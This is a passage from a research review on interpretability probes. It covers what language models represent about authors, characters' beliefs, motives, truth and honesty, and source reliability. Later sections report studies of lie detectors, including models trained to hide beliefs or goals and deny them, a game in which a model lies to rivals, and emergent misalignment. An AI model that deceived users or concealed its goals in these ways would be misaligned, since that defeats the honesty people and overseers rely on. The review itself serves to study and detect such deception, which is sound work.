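The edit may have caused the losses in the first column just by damaging the network, although the network still made legal moves more than 98 per cent of the time. Damage can't explain the rise from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like weak play, so the network then predicts weak moves, and the vector counteracts this. If so, the network infers the players' competence from the early text and uses it to predict the rest. Nobody has checked whether it updates this estimate by the right amount.

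### Human and machine authors

Researchers can also know for certain whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Represented but misread* compared how well a classifier based on word frequencies, linear probes, and the models' own answers could tell which it was. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The models were six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

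The table gives the sensitivity d′, where 0 is chance and a negative value means the judge tends to order the texts the wrong way round. For the models' answers, d′ is based on the relative probabilities of "AI" and "human". All rows except the first show medians across models.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 or more |
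| Probes | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Base models' answers | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Post-trained models' answers | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The probes did far better than the models' answers, so the models' internal states contained information that the answers did not reflect. But word frequencies worked about as well as the probes, so the internal states could have encoded each text's vocabulary without any inference about its author.

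The probes had also learned something narrower than AI authorship in general. A probe trained on the newspaper segments had a sensitivity of about −0.5 on the chat messages, so the features that distinguish AI-written news articles can evidently be more typical of human-written messages in chat.

Post-training reduced the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt, by 0.34 on average. The study located the change by swapping activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. From the middle layers onward, swapping the vectors for the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred the change, while swapping those for the text itself had no effect. In the early layers of one model, the vectors for the text also contributed. Post-training mostly changed how these two models used the information, though in some other models it also made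 the information harder to decode at the point of answering.

A little training could make the model's answers reflect the information. The researcher fine-tuned one base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments raised the model's sensitivity from −0.1 to 2.2 on the newspaper segments but lowered it from 0.0 to −0.6 on the chat messages. Its answers on the chat messages correlated with the outputs of a news probe trained on the original base model (rank correlation 0.68). The model had learned to use a signal it already carried, even where that signal was misleading.

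The study also used a collection of genuine and fake hotel reviews that is common in research on lie detection. Probes separated them with a sensitivity between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with 2.4 using word frequencies and between 0.0 and 0.9 for the models' answers. The base models mostly judged by tone, calling favourable reviews genuine. Post-training largely removed this tendency in five of the six models, but the post-trained models called 83 to 92 per cent of all reviews genuine.

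### What a character believes

Vocabulary is a less likely explanation when the answer depends on how several facts in a text combine. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories about characters who may hold false beliefs. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about the pitcher follows.

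| Version | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The statement's truth depends only on which milk it names, but whether Noor believes it also depends on what she saw. Neither clue helps predict her belief without the other, so a classifier that adds up separate evidence from each word can't predict it.

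Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Many heads carried information about whether a statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what a character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

The researchers then pushed these activations in the direction that represents "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31 to 58 per cent. In DeepSeek-7B, that share rose only from 37 to 38 per cent, because the push mostly fixed errors on one version while causing errors on the other.

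Pushing Mistral along the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, but pushing it along a related direction did change its answers. A weak effect may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) treats an accurate probe with a weak effect on behaviour as evidence that the probe has found a quirk of the dataset, a conclusion that would have been premature here.

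Noor is a character in a story whose author knows what is in the pitcher, and the story states exactly what she saw. But a reader of a blender review has to infer what the reviewer believes without being told what the reviewer has seen.

### What the sender of a message wants

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied the goal of a message's author. Someone tells a chatbot about something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The message ends the same way in both cases, but an opening clause sets the goal, for example by saying that the sender is proud of it or would rather hear the flaws now.

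Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening, trained a probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that used only the words scored 48 per cent, about chance, because the words in one opening did not help classify another. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 74 per cent at layer 6 and 100 per cent at layer 24. It did almost as well on the base model, so post-training did not create the ability.

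The senders in this test practically state what they want. In a harder version, they only hint at it, for example by mentioning that the object is a birthday present for their mother or is going into a portfolio. Probes on six models recovered the implied goal 87 to 95 per cent of the time, but predictions from the words alone were now right 65 per cent of the time. Kwon also tested whether the probe was detecting warmth. A probe trained on warm messages still identified the goal in neutral ones 63 to 83 per cent of the time, which suggests that warmth explains part of the result but not all.

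Qwen's replies often did not fit the person's goal. It withheld feedback from only 65 per cent of the people who wanted recognition, and steering raised this to 98 per cent. Steering along the difference between the average activations for the two goals did not work at the layer where the probe was most accurate, but steering along the probe's own direction worked at a later layer. At full strength, steering could also override an explicit request. Three of the six models withheld feedback from people who wanted recognition at least 82 per cent of the time without steering, so the gap between internal information and behaviour varies between models.

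Kwon's experiment comes closest to testing whether models track beliefs about an author's goals, but it includes only two goals, and the sender has no reason to hide either.

### Four motives for reporting a colleague

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague has been billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Five language models ranked the doctor's moral character across these cases much as people did, but on a six-point scale they rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher on average than people did, and the wish to harm others 1.07 points lower.

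These ratings fit two explanations. The models might form less suspicion than people do, or they might form it but leave it out of their ratings, perhaps because post-training discourages them from accusing a whistleblower of malice. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by comparing a model's ratings with its activations. They studied four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

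Wu and Shi wrote a separate set of texts about 70 everyday events to give the probes examples with a clear motive. In one, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. The four versions differ only in the last sentence, which says that Tom thinks people should respect rules, worries about the dog being alone all day, hopes to get the larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. The background and action are the same for every motive, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the topic. Three volunteers' judgments matched the intended motive 98 per cent of the time.

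The model was the post-trained version of Gemma 4 12B. It answered as a survey respondent of a given age and gender, rating statements such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others" from 1 to 6. Wu and Shi took two measurements at the point where it was about to answer. One was the expected rating, calculated from its probability for each number:

expected rating = Σₖ k × p(k)

The other was the score s that the probe for that motive gave to the activations. To compare them, the researchers put both on the same scale:

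reading = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s₁ is the average score for texts that state the motive, and s₀ is the average for texts that state its opposite. They treated duty and intent to harm as opposites, and also concern for others and self-interest. A reading of 1 means the motive is as strong as in the average text that states it. They rescaled the ratings in the same way.

Wu and Shi preregistered their competing hypotheses and method of analysis before the main run. They based the decisions on the cases in which Dr Bauer told the compliance department or the authorities.

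| Motive | Compliance: internal | Compliance: rating | Authorities: internal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the model's ratings and the internal readings were both near zero and did not differ significantly. Wu and Shi conclude that the model barely represents these motives and that its ratings reflect this. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the internal readings. The model attributed more duty to Dr Bauer than to people explicitly described as having acted from duty.

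The conclusion about intent to harm is less secure than it looks. The estimated differences, −0.12 and −0.15, are at the very bottom of their 95 per cent intervals, which both extend to 0.06. Since the researchers calculated the intervals by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the 70 events, nearly all the repetitions must have given higher values than the original analysis. That suggests a bias in the resampling, so the model may be holding back a little.

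Preregistration also adds less here than it would in a study of people. A pilot had already produced the same pattern, and the main run used the same model and story with new simulated respondents. Their age and gender barely affected the answers, so the new results were bound to be close to the pilot's.

### Whether the probes would have found the motives

A reading near zero is informative only if the probe would have detected the motive had it been there. Wu and Shi therefore added to the story a sentence stating the motive. When the sentence said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading for that motive rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so the probe for intent to harm evidently works on this story. A less direct hint, a reason for Dr Bauer to resent his colleague, raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

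The probe for self-interest is less convincing. When the story put the two doctors in competition for a position, the model's rating for self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The model must have used the rivalry to produce its rating, so the probe did not capture information that affected the answer. A near-zero reading may therefore mean that the probe measured the wrong part of the model's internal state.

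The result for self-interest also makes it less clear that the model exaggerates virtue in particular. When the story stated that Dr Bauer hoped to advance his career, the internal reading was between 0.57 and 0.68 and the rating was between 1.13 and 1.30, a gap as large as the one for duty. The ratings may exceed the internal readings for several motives that the model treats as obvious, good or bad. This would not explain the result for concern for others, where the internal reading was close to zero.

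### Motives in the model's own words

A model asked to rate a motive might never have mentioned that motive itself. Wu and Shi therefore gave Gemma a similar story about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues misled customers, and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". In an earlier study, 201 people had explained the same behaviour in their own words.

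Depending on what Stephan did, between 9 and 16 per cent of people mentioned him wanting to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1 per cent of Gemma's completions. Giving Stephan a grudge in the story raised Gemma's figure to between 55 and 93 per cent, while a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left it at 7 per cent or less. Gemma can therefore attribute malice readily, but it requires a stronger reason than people do.

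The completions did not overstate virtuous motives as the ratings did. When Stephan reported the problem internally, Gemma mentioned duty in 35 per cent of completions, compared with 73 per cent of people's answers. The completions also changed when the irrelevant detail about the armchair was added. Gemma's figure for duty rose from 35 to 72 per cent when Stephan reported internally, but fell from 35 to 9 per cent when he went to the authorities.

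Neither comparison shows that Gemma is wrong about whistleblowers, because Dr Bauer and Stephan are invented and people may be too suspicious. Four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated whistleblowers as less self-interested and less hostile than people did, but the researchers had no access to these models' activations.

The results also do not establish that post-training made Gemma charitable, because the base model used too narrow a range of ratings for Wu and Shi to compare the two models usefully.

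### Changing the motive inside the model

Wu and Shi also steered Gemma. They took the average activations for texts that stated a motive, subtracted those for texts that stated its opposite, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at the answer. Adding about nine tenths of the difference raised the ratings for intent to harm and self-interest to the human average. For concern for others, subtracting about a quarter of the difference lowered the rating to the human average.

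The rating for duty, by contrast, barely moved until the push reached four fifths of the full difference, and then dropped steeply. If the rating were a smooth readout of an internal estimate, we would expect it to change more gradually.

The pushes also affected motives other than the intended one. Increasing intent to harm raised self-interest by nearly the amount needed to match people and, oddly, also raised concern for others. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists selectivity as an open question about such interventions. Gemma's activations may distinguish good motives from bad ones more clearly than they distinguish bad motives from each other.

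In an earlier test on intent to harm, Wu and Shi also pushed the model's internal state along the direction that the probe used. Moderate pushes had almost no effect, and much larger ones stopped the model from answering with a number. The model therefore does not necessarily use the feature that best reveals the motive to a researcher.

### From a reading to a probability

The value of 0.69 for duty marks a position between two sets of texts. It does not mean that the model assigns a 69 per cent probability to Dr Bauer having acted from duty. A model might reach this value because it is unsure about the motive, or because it is sure that the motive was a moderate sense of duty.

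Many probes output a probability, but that probability depends on the mix of training examples the researcher chose. A probe trained on equal numbers of reviews from buyers and promoters will overstate the chance that a promoter wrote a given review on a site where promoters are rare. Researchers also can't infer from the probe's output which prior the language model uses.

One way to test for a prior is to change it. In some prompts, *Represented but misread* told the models that AI had written either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts. For an ideal observer, this difference changes the log odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

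ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' answers shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models shifted too far, by 3.67 to 10.93, and by different amounts for different texts. When the prompt gave the same information but put the share of human texts first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61.

This test measured the models' answers, and an internal estimate might account for the prior better than those answers did. The studies of chess skill, Noor's beliefs, senders' goals and Dr Bauer's motives did not vary how common each possibility was, so they don't show whether the internal readings would change by the right amount if the prior changed.

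## Telling honesty apart from truth in internal states

Honest statements are usually true and lies are usually false, so a probe that detects truth will often appear to detect honesty. Suppose a language model processes blender reviews that contain the sentence "The jug is glass", and a probe on its activations scores the sentence high in some reviews and low in others. The probe may track whether the jug is glass, whether the reviewer believes it is, or whether a reviewer of that kind would say so. If the model wrote the sentence, the probe may instead track the model's intent to deceive.

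*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) names the four combinations of truth and belief, leaving out people who assert something without any belief about it:

| | The reviewer believes it | The reviewer disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Objective truth | Erroneous lie |
| The statement is false | Erroneous truth | Objective lie |

A buyer who trusts a misprinted box tells an erroneous truth. A promoter who thinks the jug is plastic but calls it glass to make a sale tells an erroneous lie if it turns out to be glass after all. If each kind of probe worked perfectly, it would give these readings as the model processed the review:

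| What the probe tracks | Objective truth | Erroneous truth | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | High | Low | High | Low |
| Whether the reviewer is honest | High | High | Low | Low |
| Whether such a reviewer would say it | High | High | High | High |
| Whether the model intends to deceive | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The claim fits the speaker's character in all four cases, because honest buyers say what they believe and promoters praise the jug whatever they believe. The model has no intent to deceive in any of them, since someone else is making the claim.

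Truth and honesty coincide in objective truths and objective lies, so a probe trained only on those could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated a similar problem with a game in which a prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely, then trained a probe to read the true digit from conversations with allies, where the true digit and the required answer are always the same.

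On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth, so the information was clearly still there, although this second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a copy of the digit from the prompt.

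Ordinary validation would not have caught the problem. In another of Jayabahu's tests, on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Nobody labels most training text as true or false, so it is not obvious why a language model would represent truth at all. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to do so by inferring who is writing. In their account, a persona is a group of similar authors:

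author ~ p(author | persona)

text ~ p(text | author)

The BBC and the *New York Times* are both usually accurate and share other features, such as a formal style. A model that groups such sources into a truthful persona can treat signs of that persona as evidence that the rest of a text will be accurate, even on a subject it has not seen that source cover.

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chatbot, with questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on Alpaca's activations for the question alone to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal numbers of truthful and untruthful answers, peaked at about 65 per cent, better than guessing. Something in the question, such as its style or a false assumption, may have evoked a truthful or untruthful persona. But the probe could also have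 detected which questions were easy for Alpaca. It beat guessing within five of the six largest categories, so topic alone can't explain the result, but difficulty still could, because some questions within a category are easier than others.

If a persona controls truthfulness in general, training on truthful answers should also improve answers to unrelated questions. According to an automated judge, such training raised Alpaca's rate of truthful answers from 39 to 74 per cent, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. On a second collection of misconceptions, human raters found that the rate rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from habits that suit the first collection, where the researchers note that "no" is often the right answer.

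Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers on arithmetic attributed to invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some agents usually used the true meaning of every operator and others usually used the false one. In the other version, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about others, so there was no generally truthful group.

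When a truthful group existed, probes were better at predicting whether the network would give the true answer, even for operators left out of the probes' training. The network also used an agent's record on other operators to answer for one it had never seen that agent use, favouring true answers for a reliable agent and false ones for an unreliable agent. Without a truthful group, it mostly favoured false answers even for the most reliable agent, because the most similar agent in its training data was wrong about that operator. Probes could decode both the true and the false answer from the network's last layer much better than the answer to an unrelated operation, which suggests that the network computed both and then selected one to suit the agent.

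The arithmetic experiment is good evidence that groups of similar authors can give rise to an internal signal for truthfulness. The task was easier than inferring a real author, because a label at the start of each line identified the agent. The signal also reflects reliability rather than honesty, because an agent that subtracts when it should add would write the same equations whether it was mistaken or lying. Sorting authors by this kind of truthful persona would put the mistaken buyer in the same group as the lying promoter.

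### Playing Darwin

People in the past sincerely believed many false things, which makes them useful for separating truth from belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had language models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they prepared 120 false statements that the character would have believed ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on matched topics that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). Darwin's era-believed statements include "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Because both sets are false, a probe that tracks only truth should score them alike.

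The researchers trained a truth probe on ordinary facts and used it to score these statements with Llama 3.3 70B in character. They then calculated a protection gap:

protection gap = change in era-believed score − change in era-false score

The gap was +0.93 after fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice and +0.86 when a system prompt described the character. It was positive for all 15 characters under both methods. Scores fell less for falsehoods the character believed than for falsehoods the character would have rejected.

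This does not mean that Llama came to represent Darwin's beliefs as true. Sturgeon and colleagues also used a calibrated scale, on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning raised the era-believed statements by only 0.05 on this scale. The protection gap of +0.93 must be in different units, because the researchers describe it as small, and on the calibrated scale it would span nearly the whole distance from false to true. With a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model, the gap on the calibrated scale was −0.03.

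The table compares this fine-tuning with more intensive character training and with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples (here, harmful medical advice) makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
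| Intensive character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The emergent misalignment figures are for different statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the model that only learned to answer in character usually abandoned the character's false claims when challenged, which fits the small change in its truth reading.

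Llama may also represent what a character would accept separately from what is true. A probe that distinguished statements believed in a given era from those considered false at the time was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe (cosine −0.003). However, it may instead have detected famous mistakes, such as the aether.

Longer conversations can change a truth probe's readings much more. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. Some training examples declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the probe would not merely track the expected reply. They then gave Gemma conversations in which the model claims to be conscious or praises the spiritual power of chakras. The probe's readings reversed for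 questions on those topics but hardly changed for questions on basic science.

In an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side Gemma was taking. The readings barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They evidently depended partly on what the current speaker would sincerely assert. A high score from such a probe could mean that a statement is true or only that it suits the speaker's role.

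### Lie detectors that track something else

Researchers have built many probes to detect a language model's own lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe the answer.

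In the easier version of the test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which system prompt was used. In the harder version, both answers followed the same character prompt. A further test compared true answers that disobeyed an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, when the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the probe has to favour "(13)" over "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight probes and a new one.

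| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

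All four older probes scored the obedient answer above the true one. Post-training teaches models to be truthful, so truth and obedience usually go together in a probe's training data. The new probe's data separate them by including prompts that instruct the model to answer wrongly. Its perfect score at distinguishing truth from obedience is therefore unsurprising, but it also did best on the characters.

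The new probe detects truth well but would be a poor test of an author's honesty. Its designers want it to flag the flat-earther's false claims even if the flat-earther believes them, because the claims misinform users either way.

How researchers obtain lies also affects what a probe learns. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reported that probes could distinguish deceptive from honest arguments by language models with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They obtained the deceptive arguments by asking models to defend wrong answers, which they concede may not be true deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) found a related problem in the MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues. One prompt has the model play a secret service agent whom the president questions about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described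 the agent's posture and steady voice in its answer, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They interpret this as a sign that Gemini's false statements about its identity may have been honest.

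Even probes trained on reliable labels may not detect lies in general. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained six types of probe on some kinds of lie and tested them on four others. Each type of probe had an average AUROC between 0.41 and 0.48, no better than chance. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93, so the models' activations contained usable information about each kind.

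### A model's lies and an author's lies

Some newer probes can detect lies that the text doesn't reveal. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) trained 13 models to hide a belief or habit, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held it. One model uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Detectors without access to the reasoning had median balanced accuracies (0.5 is chance) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these trained models.

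Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with more training data and probes that combine many layers and tokens. Their probes are meant to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false, whether or not they are. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. With the reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

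Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial was simpler and did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

Both methods can work because whatever the model believes about its own goal is inside the model. The two denials contained the same words, but the models had different parameters and so processed them differently. A human author's beliefs are not stored in the model that reads their text, so identical reviews by a buyer and a promoter produce identical activations. In the notation for information introduced earlier,

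I(author's honesty; activations) ≤ I(author's honesty; text)

where the text includes everything in the prompt. No probe can recover more about the author than the text provides, which may be very little, as the near-chance results of Velutharambath and colleagues suggest.

Detecting a model's lie also means comparing a statement with the model's beliefs, but an author's honesty depends on what the author believes. Suppose the jug is plastic and the model represents it as plastic. A lie detector that transferred perfectly to reviews would flag a buyer as lying for sincerely calling the jug glass. It would also pass a promoter as honest for calling it plastic while believing it is glass.

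Chatbots can make the same mistake when asked to judge a text. Velutharambath and colleagues found that the models they tested often called a statement truthful because it was factually correct or plausible, and gave facts more weight than the writer's intent.

### A crossed experiment

To isolate an author's honesty, an experiment has to vary it independently of truth. Suppose a prompt contains a manufacturer's specification for a blender, a private message in which the reviewer tells a friend what they think the jug is made of, and then the review. Each of the three says either "glass" or "plastic", which gives eight versions. Let s, m and c stand for the specification, the message and the claim in the review, with +1 for glass and −1 for plastic. If the specification is accurate and the reviewer is frank with the friend, then

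truth = c × s

honesty = c × m

where +1 means true or honest and −1 means false or dishonest. When the eight versions are equally common, truth × honesty averages zero, so knowing whether the claim is true reveals nothing about whether the reviewer is honest. None of s, m and c predicts honesty on its own either. A probe for honesty could therefore not succeed by detecting truth or the word "plastic".

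The probe might still be detecting only that two passages disagree, whoever wrote them. Researchers could check this by attributing the private message to a different customer in some prompts. The passages would still conflict, but the conflict would no longer be evidence that the reviewer was lying, so the probe's honesty reading should change. Testing the probe on other products and wordings would show whether it generalizes beyond blender jugs.

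Editing the activations would show whether the model uses the information. A shift towards "dishonest" should make it more likely that the reviewer later confesses to the friend, without changing the probability that a laboratory finds the jug to be plastic. A shift towards "false" should make the laboratory finding more likely without changing the probability of a confession.

The private message makes the reviewer's belief explicit, so a model could pass this test and still be unable to recognise dishonesty in ordinary reviews. A harder version would use only what real authors wrote. The datasets of Velutharambath and colleagues would be suitable because some of the writers' beliefs were false. Researchers could also vary the stated share of honest texts to test whether the model's internal estimate reflects the prior.

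A search of arXiv, which did not cover blogs or forums, found no study that varies truth and a human author's honesty independently and reads a model's internal states. The closest experiments use stories about Noor's milk pitcher and, in work by Sturgeon and colleagues, historical statements. Both vary truth independently of what someone believes, but neither includes a person who says something they believe is false.

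## Whether fine-tuning teaches models which documents to believe

A model could track authors' honesty as it processes their reviews and still learn the same things from honest and dishonest reviews. Models acquire most of their knowledge in training, from documents whose authors vary greatly in honesty. If a model used its estimate of the author during training, a promoter's claim that a blender's jug is glass would affect its later answers less than the same claim from a buyer.

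### Documents in the prompt and documents in training

When a user puts a review in the prompt, it affects the answer only through the model's activations. The model's parameters stay the same, so the review has no effect on other conversations. The model can also combine the review with anything else in the prompt, such as a note that the reviewer works for the manufacturer.

Fine-tuning on the same review changes the parameters so that its words become more probable. If someone later asks what the jug is made of, neither the review nor the note is in the prompt, and the answer depends on what the parameters retained. The model might have learned that the jug is glass, or only that promoters call it glass:

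| | It learned that the jug is glass | It learned that promoters say so |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "glass" in a promoter's review | Rises | Rises |
| Probability of "glass" in a laboratory report | Rises | Barely changes |

If the training text contains promoters' reviews but no laboratory reports, both outcomes reduce the loss equally, so which one occurs depends on how the network generalises.

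Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning on the same data. In one dataset, each sentence named a fictional celebrity and then described them, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...". Gemini 1.5 Flash could almost always supply the name from the description when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on it. The difference was smaller on other datasets, but learning from the prompt was usually more flexible.

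To apply a warning to a claim elsewhere in a document, a model must also combine two pieces of information, so it might succeed when the document is in the prompt but fail when it is trained on the document. Even in the prompt, models don't always use information about a source well. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models changed their answers only slightly more for reliable news sites than for unreliable ones.

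### Two news sources that disagree

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) tested whether the base model GPT-3 could learn from its training data which of two sources to believe. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unsourced description that matched one outlet's version. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, then asked the fine-tuned model what the other 20 chatbots did.

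| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned to favour the more reliable outlet, but it is harder to say whether it had a calibrated estimate of that outlet's reliability. In the third row, it matched TechNews 92 per cent of the time. A model that sampled its answers from an ideal posterior would match TechNews about 75 per cent of the time, and one that always gave the most probable answer would match it every time.

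The model only had to recall the descriptions. When Berglund and colleagues tried having it act on the descriptions from TechNews, the more reliable outlet, the early results were inconclusive. The experiment also doesn't show that the model learned less from BusinessNews, because the model may have learned both outlets' versions equally well and produced the TechNews version when asked.

### Tags that change what a model learns

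In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) separated learning about the sources from learning new claims. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

In the first stage, some training examples were definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition was preceded by a tag, which was a random string of letters. Other examples were questions and answers about the same aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". One tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that did not. For example, a definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc had lived in the UK. The model could thus learn which tag was reliable.

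The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. It had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Afterwards, the model still answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name.

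The model learned to predict both kinds of definition almost equally well, as measured by training loss, but it applied the reliable ones more when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later examples.

The effect depended on how well the tags predicted reliability in the first stage. The model ignored the tags when each was right half the time. When the tags were 95 per cent accurate, the model relied on them more than on the evidence about individual aliases. It learned a false definition with the usually reliable tag better than a true one with the usually unreliable tag.

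On the direct question about names, however, the model did better with definitions that had a tag it had never seen than with those that had the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the result reversed when they combined the two stages. The model may believe new sources by default and have mainly learned to discount the unreliable one.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) interpret both this experiment and the TechNews experiment as a model inferring a source's reliability from training data. As with the truthful personas of Joshi and colleagues, the inference is about reliability rather than honesty.

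Labels can also mark which documents are worth remembering. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), adding junk to the training data cut the useful knowledge a model stored to a twentieth. When a special token preceded every useful document, the model stored half as much as it did without the junk, although nobody told it what the token meant. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, "useful" here depended on how often the data covered a subject, and the documents didn't contradict one another.

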